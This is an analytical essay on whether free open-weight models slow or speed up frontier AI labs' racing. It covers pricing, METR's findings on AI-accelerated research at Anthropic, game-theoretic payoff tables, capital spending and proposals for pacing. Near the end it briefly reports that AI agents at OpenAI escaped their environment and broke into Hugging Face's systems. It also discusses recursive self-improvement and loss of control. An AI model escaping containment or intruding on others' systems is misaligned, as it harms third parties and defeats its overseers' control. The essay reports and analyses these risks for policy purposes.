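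The $5 million is a misleading measure of what followers spend, because it pays for further training on an open-weight model that somebody else has already built. Lambert expects those base models to cost billions. If nobody publishes them, followers lose this cheap option.

Whether the premium lasts depends on whether prices are what Matsuoka calls sticky or coupled. Prices are sticky if contracts, legal requirements and the trouble of switching keep frontier models expensive while other models get cheaper. They are coupled if software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model lowers frontier prices too. He thinks 10% to 20% of tokens could plausibly earn a premium price. With sticky prices, hardware bought in 2028 or 2029 breaks even if 10% to 17% of its tokens earn that premium. With coupled prices and a lasting memory shortage, the break-even share is 21% to 38%.

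His five scenarios for 2030 give neither forecast a clear majority.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens to closed labs |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of older chips dominate | 25% | They rent computing capacity instead of building it |
| Demand absorbs all the new capacity | 20% | They keep a premium for reliability on long tasks |
| Value moves to the software around models | 18% | They handle the difficult requests that cheaper models pass on |
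| Commodity crash | 25% | A major lab needs new funding or a merger |
| The world splits into separate markets | 12% | Western labs regain power over prices |

Closed labs keep a premium in three of these scenarios, which have a combined probability of 50%. The probabilities are one person's judgement, and his estimate for the crash went from 15% to 30%, then down to 25%, over five revisions.

When Matsuoka finished the paper in early July, about a week before K3 appeared, companies had begun to ration their use of AI. He warned that earlier growth forecasts might be obsolete and wanted two quarters of new data before deciding. The first of those quarters doesn't look like a crash. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 31 trillion tokens a week in late May to 164 trillion in October, though some of that work probably moved there from elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter.

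Frontier prices have not followed the cheapest models' prices down either. Anthropic's Opus models cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens in May, and Opus 5.5 now costs $20. Over the same period DeepSeek raised its prices, so the gap narrowed from both ends. This fits sticky pricing better than coupled pricing, but the evidence is weak because it covers only a few months during a shortage of computing capacity. Prices are more likely to collapse once there is spare capacity.

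The premium forecast describes 2026 better, but under it the labs keep racing only while premium sales grow as fast as training costs. Those costs rise 1.9-fold to 2.25-fold a year on Matsuoka's figures, so sales must grow by about 17% to 22% a quarter if the lead and margin stay constant. Anthropic's sales are growing much faster than that for now. Under the depreciation study's payback rule, a $1.5 billion training run must produce a version that quickly reaches annual sales of $4 billion to $5 billion, a small part of the $80 billion a year that Anthropic was earning from all its models by late October. For the runs that Matsuoka expects in 2030, a single version would need to reach annual sales of between $48 billion and $119 billion.

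## What reasons to race do not depend on selling models?

Even if sales never reach that scale, a lab can use a model it doesn't sell to build the next one. A government may also want a stronger model than a rival country's, whether or not the model makes a profit.

### Putting a model to work on its successor

People at a frontier lab spend much of their time writing code, preparing training data, running experiments and finding out why a training run went wrong. A good enough model can do part of this work, so the next model arrives sooner. If that model is better at the same work, the one after it may arrive sooner still. A lab can start this process of recursive self-improvement without customers, though it does need chips.

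A lab may gain more by keeping a model private than by selling it. Distillers can't copy a model without its outputs, and Epoch AI notes that labs could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the model as able to find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. A lab that withholds a dangerous model can still use it for research, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab is being cautious or trying to get ahead.

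Free models also weaken this motive because rivals can use them in their own research, though this effect is less direct than the effect on sales. A lab that sold nothing would also struggle to pay for its chips. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute.

Labs use better models internally than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that labs run their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That number is a loose guess, but a lab can clearly get more out of a model than an ordinary customer can.

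### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that this is already happening comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks whose results a computer can grade.

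The main published measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

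METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make recent progress look faster, or may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do.

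Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is some evidence for the research motive, since Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could gain from knowing how its research works. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

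In August, Anthropic claimed less of a speedup than METR later found, even though a company about to sell shares might want to look as if it is speeding up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a separate threshold, for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The company counts this threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest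 sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this second threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

To double the overall rate of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the speedup required.

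Yearly progress is the sum of a contribution c from more training compute and a contribution m from better methods. If c stays the same, doubling the total means raising m to 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times its old value. That is 2.5 times if compute used to contribute half as much as methods did, and 3 times if they contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

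Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of research is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doing two to three times as much research takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

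Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, based an estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Google's experience is some evidence for their view.

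### Google reports no overall acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it reports that AI is automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work or more rose from about 44% to 91% between April and September, but humans still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. If AI's share of the coding can double without research accelerating significantly, the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of research speed.

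In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. However, he did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

These statements are compatible, because AI may have helped a great deal with particular models without yet raising the overall pace, or the pace may have risen since October. The rapid releases don't show which is true. Google released four Gemini 4 models within five weeks, or seven weeks by the dates in 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But one is for long, difficult reasoning, another is for speed, and a third balances ability and cost, so the four releases weren't four successive advances.

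Google also benefits when an executive suggests to a newspaper that the lab is getting faster, whereas reporting an acceleration in a safety document invites demands for stricter safeguards. The October finding is more detailed but is the older of the two.

### What happens to a three-month lag

Suppose a follower is three months behind. If Google's finding holds for every lab, the follower stays three months behind and has three months of progress to make up, where one month of progress is the amount the frontier used to advance in a month. A lab that withheld its best model would lose sales and gain little research speed.

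If METR's estimate is right, the outcome depends on whether the follower's research also speeds up. It might do so three months after the leader's, if an open-weight model then helps the follower as much as the private model helped the leader. The follower would still be three months behind, but those three months would contain six months of progress at the earlier pace.

If the follower stays at the old pace, it falls steadily further behind. After a year, it reaches a level that a leader moving at twice the old pace passed 7.5 months earlier. The table shows other speeds, including 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, which METR says wouldn't surprise it.

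| Leader's speed compared with before | Lag after a year | Time the follower then needs to match the leader's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.3 times | 5.1 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 27 months |

METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, a year ago. In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026. But Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind in November. That gap is hard to explain if trailing labs had stayed at their old pace. They have probably sped up too, by distilling better models and using those models in their own research.

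Those lags compare released models, so the leaders' lead in unreleased models could still have grown. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, which suggests that most of that acceleration is already visible in released models.

A short lead matters far more if research keeps getting faster. Suppose the leading lab's pace doubles every six months and the follower stays three months behind. After one year, that three-month lag contains about 10 months of progress at the original pace, and after two years about 41. Nobody has shown that research will speed up like this. METR understands that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could come soon.

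Automated research also favours the developer with the most compute, even if everyone uses the same model. By Cotra's formula, a lab with ten times its follower's compute and a human team of the same size does research about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If AI replaces both teams and each developer runs as many copies as its chips allow, the lab has ten times the labour and ten times the experiment compute, so it does research ten times as fast. Publishing the weights gives the follower the same model, but not enough chips to run as many copies.

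### Governments that want power, not profit

A government that wants a strong model for its army or intelligence services cares about how its abilities compare with a rival's, so it still has a reason to race when free models reduce what customers will pay labs. Open weights can make the race cheaper to enter without reducing the value to a government of being ahead.

Suppose a country values matching its rival's best model at $15 billion, but doing so would cost $20 billion, so it doesn't try. Then somebody publishes a model that gets it most of the way there, and the remaining cost falls to $8 billion. If being almost level is worth nothing, the country now pays the $8 billion. The rival loses its lead and has a reason to spend more as well.

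But if being almost level is worth $10 billion, the country gets that benefit from the free download. The last step would add only $5 billion and cost $8 billion, so the country doesn't take it. Open weights encourage state spending when governments believe that only the best model counts, and may discourage it when they mainly fear being left far behind. The saving may be smaller than in this example, because the country would still have to work out how to build the next model.

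The United States government already treats frontier models as more than products. Goldstein reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and that the company lost customers as a result. Anthropic had also reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

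Rivalry doesn't force a government to race, though. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized a list of possible American strategies in his newsletter. One is acceleration, in which the government relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. Another is deterrence, in which the United States stops its own frontier development above set thresholds and prevents foreign programmes from going further, by destroying them if necessary. A country that chose deterrence would care as much about relative power as one that chose acceleration.

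### Getting there first

Some people in the labs believe that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will get most of the gain. That belief is at least coherent if progress speeds up so much that a three-month lead amounts to years of progress at today's pace, and it could justify training at a loss for a long time. It is much weaker if followers keep speeding up too, or if progress reaches a limit that more research can't remove. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that Google still aims to be the first to reach AGI.

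Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a developer that takes safety seriously should be among those building it at the frontier. A careful lab with a three-month lead has three months to find a new danger before others can build the same system. But if the pace of progress doubles, the lab has to examine twice as much new capability in that time. Any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the race speeds up.

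A place at the frontier attracts money as well as researchers. 商傳媒 reports that Recursive, a startup working on AI self-improvement, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. But the money isn't wholly separate from sales, since Recursive's investors presumably expect a profit eventually.

### Is it in anyone's interest to go fast?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that any of this makes AI a true arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes between people racing and people being in a situation where racing serves their interests. For example, chess champions can play furiously at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. The title's analogy is to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

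The point applies directly to recursive self-improvement, because a lab would gain nothing by being the first to build AI that people can't control. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's own warning from June that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

Even if racing is dangerous, a selfish lab may still have reason to race, because slowing down doesn't protect it from its rivals' AI. If a rival loses control of its AI, both labs may be harmed. A selfish lab therefore considers only how much danger it adds by going fast, which may be small if others are already going fast.

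This example uses invented numbers to show when the reply works. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. They share it equally if they move at the same speed, and otherwise the faster lab takes it all. Each lab loses 1,000 if there is a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 2% if both labs go slowly, 10% if only one goes fast, and 12% if both go fast. The table gives the first lab's expected result.

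| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 30 | −100 |
| Lab goes fast | 0 | −70 |

If the rival goes fast, the lab should too, because holding back would lower the risk by only two percentage points and give up half the prize. But if the rival goes slowly, the lab does better by also going slowly. Grace is right about this case. The labs race only because each expects the other to, and both would prefer that neither did.

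Now suppose the probability of disaster is 6% if one lab goes fast and 10% if both do. Going fast gives a lab 40 rather than 30 if its rival goes slowly, and −50 rather than −60 if its rival goes fast. This is a real arms race, because each lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both went slowly. With this prize and this loss from disaster, a lab gains from going fast only if doing so adds less than five percentage points of risk.

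Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a lab can't justify racing just because its rivals race. The numbers also leave out harm to people outside the labs, who bear the risk without a share of the prize. And the reply holds only if rivals keep their speed whatever the lab does. That may be true of another frontier lab with its own compute, but a follower that relies on distillation slows down when it has no better model to learn from. Holding back therefore reduces the danger from such followers by more than the reply implies.

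Anthropic's June report is closer to the second case. It warns that labs would have an enormous incentive to break a pause secretly, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". If that is right, any agreement to limit self-improvement needs a way to detect cheating. In the first case, the labs would mainly need to convince each other that they had slowed down.

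## What have the labs done as open-weight models came closer?

Two surprises from Chinese developers offer a rough test of whether free models slow the race or speed it up. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. If free models remove the profit from training, the frontier labs should have spent less afterwards, released models less often and progressed more slowly. If labs earn money only while they are ahead, they should have done the opposite, though prices could fall in either case.

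K3 wasn't clearly closer to the frontier than R1 had been. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was 3.0 points below the best closed model on its release day, and K3 was 5.2 points below. Closed models had passed R1's score 34 days before its release, and K3's score 133 days before its release. On Raschka's index, the order is reversed, with lags of 130 days for R1 and 95 for K3. The two models differed more in how useful they were to customers. SemiAnalysis says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

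### What the largest technology companies spent

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made no visible cut to their planned capital spending in the three months after K3 appeared. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Two weeks after K3 appeared, Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the expected figure for 2026 at $745 billion. In October, Fortune reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together these come to as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

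R1 didn't visibly slow the growth of AI computing either. According to Taboga, Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but Epoch's researchers can't distinguish that from chance or from a lull between generations of chips.

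The same four companies and Oracle have also signed contracts for spending in later years, which Bloomberg totaled at more than $3 trillion in late October. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion.

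According to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's count, the total includes content licences at Alphabet and Amazon and consumer hardware at Meta, but not existing leases or debt. It is therefore not a budget for training AI. Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion left out Oracle, and Microsoft's figure for orders still dates from the end of June, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how much the companies signed after K3.

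### Why a long lease keeps the chips running

Some of the leases run for 30 years, and nearly half of Meta's total is for data center leases that haven't started yet. Once a company signs a lease, it has little chance to reverse the decision.

Suppose a company leases a data center for $1 billion a year and spends another $300 million a year running it. It should sign the lease only if it expects the computing power to earn at least $1.3 billion a year. If a free model later cuts those earnings to $800 million, the company loses $500 million a year by running the data center and $1 billion by closing it, so it keeps it running. Unless it can transfer the lease, it should close the data center only if earnings fall below $300 million. Between $300 million and $1.3 billion, the company loses money but keeps supplying computing power, which labs can then rent cheaply for training.

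Capital spending therefore lags behind changes in what companies believe. If these companies had lost faith in AI the day after K3 appeared, they would still have had to pay for buildings and equipment they had already ordered. New contracts are better evidence of their current views than capital spending, and cancelled contracts are better still.

The pressure to stop may come from lenders instead. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash on new equipment and buildings than their operations bring in (negative free cash flow). Oracle's free cash flow was already negative, and the company expects that to end in 2028, partly by getting suppliers and customers to pay more of the initial cost.

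Some of the labs' own contracts are harder to exit than others. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but that contract has a 90-day exit clause. If Anthropic can use the clause at any time, it is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion, or three months of payments. Some of the labs' commitments also pay for data centers that the technology companies have leased or built, so adding Anthropic's roughly $800 billion to Bloomberg's $3 trillion would count some capacity twice.

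### The labs' own budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish quarterly figures for training alone, so outsiders can't compare their training budgets before and after K3. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which rose by 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue rose by a little under 50%. The increase makes a retreat seem unlikely, but part of the spending went to serving customers, and Anthropic had to buy some capacity at short notice.

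Investors kept funding the labs. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic then raised about $81 billion more by selling shares to the public in November, four months after K3. Lambert had expected open-weight models to make investors less generous, and they may have, but Anthropic wasn't short of money.

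OpenAI had also planned for years of losses. 虎嗅网's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), a Chinese analysis published two weeks after K3, cites internal forecasts that OpenAI would use up about $218 billion of cash between 2026 and 2029 and might not break even until 2030. Nobody outside the company knows whether K3 changed those plans.

### Quick replies and modest price cuts

Frontier labs responded to both releases within days. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3. On Epoch's index, both scored higher than the open-weight model they followed, but neither beat the best closed model. Opus 5 scored 161.6, slightly below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June.

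The labs can't have built these models in response to K3. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the training data for Opus 5 ran to May 2026, two months before K3. At most, K3 hastened the launch of a model that was finished or nearly so. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs keep trained models in reserve for such occasions, but finds no public evidence to confirm it.

Over longer periods, Epoch AI's data show that releases of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doubled after R1, with no similar increase so far after K3. The data list ten models in the six months before R1 and twenty in the six months after. They list twenty in the six months before K3 and four in the next six and a half weeks, when the earlier rate would have produced about five. These counts treat smaller versions and updates as separate models, so they overstate how often the labs had something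 new. Epoch collected the data on 1 September and may not yet have tested the latest releases, so the count after K3 may be low.

Some companies eased off that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August to a motor race under a caution flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back, mainly for stated safety reasons, though Siegler notes that cynics suspected a shortage of compute or a wish to control costs before selling shares. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had also said they were content to let others lead. Both companies invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit from the frontier without reaching it themselves. Fewer companies may therefore race even as total spending rises.

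The labs cut prices, but by less than one might expect when a free equivalent exists. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. The best-documented cut after that came in June 2025, when OpenAI lowered the price of o3 by 80%. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI was responding to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that performed nearly as well for a quarter of the price.

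K3 put less pressure on prices because Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's standard price for its mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40, 20% less than Fable 5 cost when K3 appeared. Some Chinese developers had been raising prices. Z.ai, for example, charged 67% to 100% more for GLM-5, released in February 2026, than it had charged before.

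Closed labs also overtake one another quickly. On LMArena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better, the top position changed hands 21 times in 39 months, and no model held it for longer than five months. Closed labs would therefore have to keep releasing models even if nobody published any weights.

OpenAI also published weights of its own in August 2025. Its larger gpt-oss model scored 140.7 on Epoch's index, one point above R1. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0.

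### Did progress speed up?

Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but this faster pace began before R1. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses link the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models.

The table shows how much the best closed score rose in the 116 days before each open-weight release and in the 116 days after it. K3's launch and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 were also 116 days apart, which is where the figure comes from.

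| Open-weight release | Best closed score that day | Gain in the previous 116 days | Gain in the next 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 162.5 | 3.9 | 11.5 |

Progress slowed slightly after R1 and sped up sharply after K3. Progress also slowed after R1 over a longer period, from a gain of 16.5 points in the year before to 12.4 in the year after. The earlier year includes the jump to reasoning models, so the slowdown may be unrelated to R1.

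The gain after K3 depends heavily on the dates compared. The best score didn't rise in the first six and a half weeks, so a comparison ending on 1 September would have shown no gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169 and Fable 5.2 reached 174. The labs had also been holding models back that summer, so some of the progress that appeared in the autumn was probably made earlier.

Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch's trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. For early November, that range was about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 was at the very top. Such a score would be unusual but not extraordinary if the old trend still held. Epoch also changed its scoring method at about the same time, which moved scores by about one point on average.

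Even if progress did accelerate, that wouldn't show that K3 was the cause. AI's growing contribution to research is at least as likely a cause, and Anthropic may have begun work on Fable 5.2 before K3 appeared. A high score is also an imperfect measure of useful ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

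### How investors reacted

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how financial markets moved around the two releases. For R1, the study measures the change from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, because prices moved only after outside analyses of the model had circulated. For K3, it measures the change from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | Around R1 | Around K3 |
|---|---|---|
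| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor companies | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

The overall falls around R1 and K3 were almost identical, but chipmakers fell the most around R1, while Z.ai and MiniMax, K3's open-weight rivals, fell the most around K3.

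Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Outside estimates for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were $79 million and $170 million. If labs could train strong models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. K3 was released without such a claim and cost nearly as much to use as some leading closed models, so investors mainly learned that customers had another supplier.

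Labs that give up training need fewer chips, so if investors had expected K3 to end the race, chipmakers' shares should have been among those that fell the most. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% around K3, but the whole market was falling. Subtracting the change in the Nasdaq 100 leaves a loss of 14 percentage points around R1 and only 1.5 around K3. This correction is crude because Nvidia is a large part of that index and may normally move more than the index does.

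Taboga doesn't make such a correction or try to separate the effect of the models from other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the general fall in chip stocks and the war with Iran may also have affected prices in July. Other news could also have raised prices, so the releases may have lowered them by more than the measured falls. The exact dates of the periods are partly a matter of judgement, and Moonshot didn't publish K3's weights until 27 July, ten days after the July period ended.

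Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Their fears about Nvidia in January 2025 look mistaken, since the company's revenue nearly doubled over the following year.

### The spending nobody can observe

The comparisons so far are equally consistent with open-weight models having raised or lowered the labs' spending, because they leave out what the labs would have spent if those models had never become so good. If the four technology companies would have planned to spend $900 billion in 2026 without strong open-weight models, then their actual plans of $740 billion are 18% lower because of open weights, even though spending rose by 80% in a year. If they would have planned to spend $600 billion, then open weights raised spending by 23%.

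Researchers often solve this problem by comparing companies affected by an event with similar companies that weren't. That is hard here because every frontier lab sells to customers who could download R1 or K3.

The labs also had other reasons to spend more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, up almost fifteenfold from $787 million a year earlier. A company growing that fast needs far more computing power, whatever models its rivals release. Open-weight models may even have increased demand by getting more people to build software that uses AI.

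In Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, use of closed models grew rapidly even as their share of tokens fell. The four leading American labs' closed models handled 0.34 trillion tokens in a week of January 2025, 4.6 trillion a year later and 13.2 trillion in the week after K3 appeared. Their share slipped from 64% to 62% in the first year, then fell to 23% in the next six months. Most of that fall must have happened before K3, while the labs were releasing twenty models. At least on that platform, losing share to cheaper models didn't make the labs slow down.

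The evidence so far contradicts the simplest prediction, that labs would stop racing soon after a strong free model appeared, but it doesn't show that open-weight models made them race faster.

The strongest evidence against continued racing would be a frontier lab cutting its compute for training and experiments for two quarters in a row after a strong open-weight release. This would count only if the lab had enough money and chips to continue and had not agreed with its rivals to slow down. Outsiders would need separate figures for training to detect the cut. If Anthropic used the exit clause in its SpaceX contract and didn't replace the capacity, that would be weaker evidence, but it would be public.

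A long stall in capability would be another sign. If the best score for a closed model stayed at 174, it would fall below Epoch's 90% range in about August 2027, assuming the range keeps rising at its current rate. But labs might also stall because they had hit a technical limit, or seem to stall because they were withholding their best models, so a flat score would be convincing only alongside a cut in training.

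## Can the labs slow down together while others do not?

A lab might also cut its training if its rivals promised to cut theirs. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business said that frontier AI should advance more slowly. Rivals find such promises hard to keep, and the developers following these labs have made none.

### Two labs agree and a third doesn't

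The earlier example of a real arms race between two labs is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by going fast, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both went slowly than if both went fast. The prize is worth 100, and each lab loses 1,000 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 2% if neither lab goes fast, 6% if one does and 10% if both do. The table shows the first lab's expected result.

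| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 30 | −60 |
| Lab goes fast | 40 | −50 |

If both labs agree to go slowly, each ends up with 30 instead of −50, a gain of 80. But each could gain another 10 by secretly going fast.

Now suppose another developer never signs the agreement. If it stays well behind, it wins none of the prize and adds little danger, so the agreement is still worth about 80. If the labs go so slowly that the outsider overtakes them, it takes the whole prize and raises the probability of disaster by x percentage points. Each lab then expects −20 − 10x, which is still better than −50 if x is less than 3. If the outsider and the labs share the prize equally, the result is still better than −50 for x up to 6.3.

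So the agreement can still be worthwhile even if an outsider doesn't join. In this example, a lab adds four points of risk by going fast. The labs would have done better to race if the outsider is equally reckless and takes the whole prize, but they still do better to agree if all three share it. They avoid the problem altogether if they slow down only as far as their lead allows.

### From a petition to a delay

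The public effort to slow down began in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't promise to slow anything down themselves. The think tank IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatures. IFP also complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, which may have made the statement easier to sign.

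In August, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. It later resumed only some of this work, under stronger controls, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no lab understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

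On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they can verify. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and left the other two to negotiation.

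Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to exhibit the dangers that researchers now want to study. Today's models exhibit them, so another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided labs spend the time on alignment.

The other labs answered within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX's AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the labs need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes gives a speed or a date. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators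 too.

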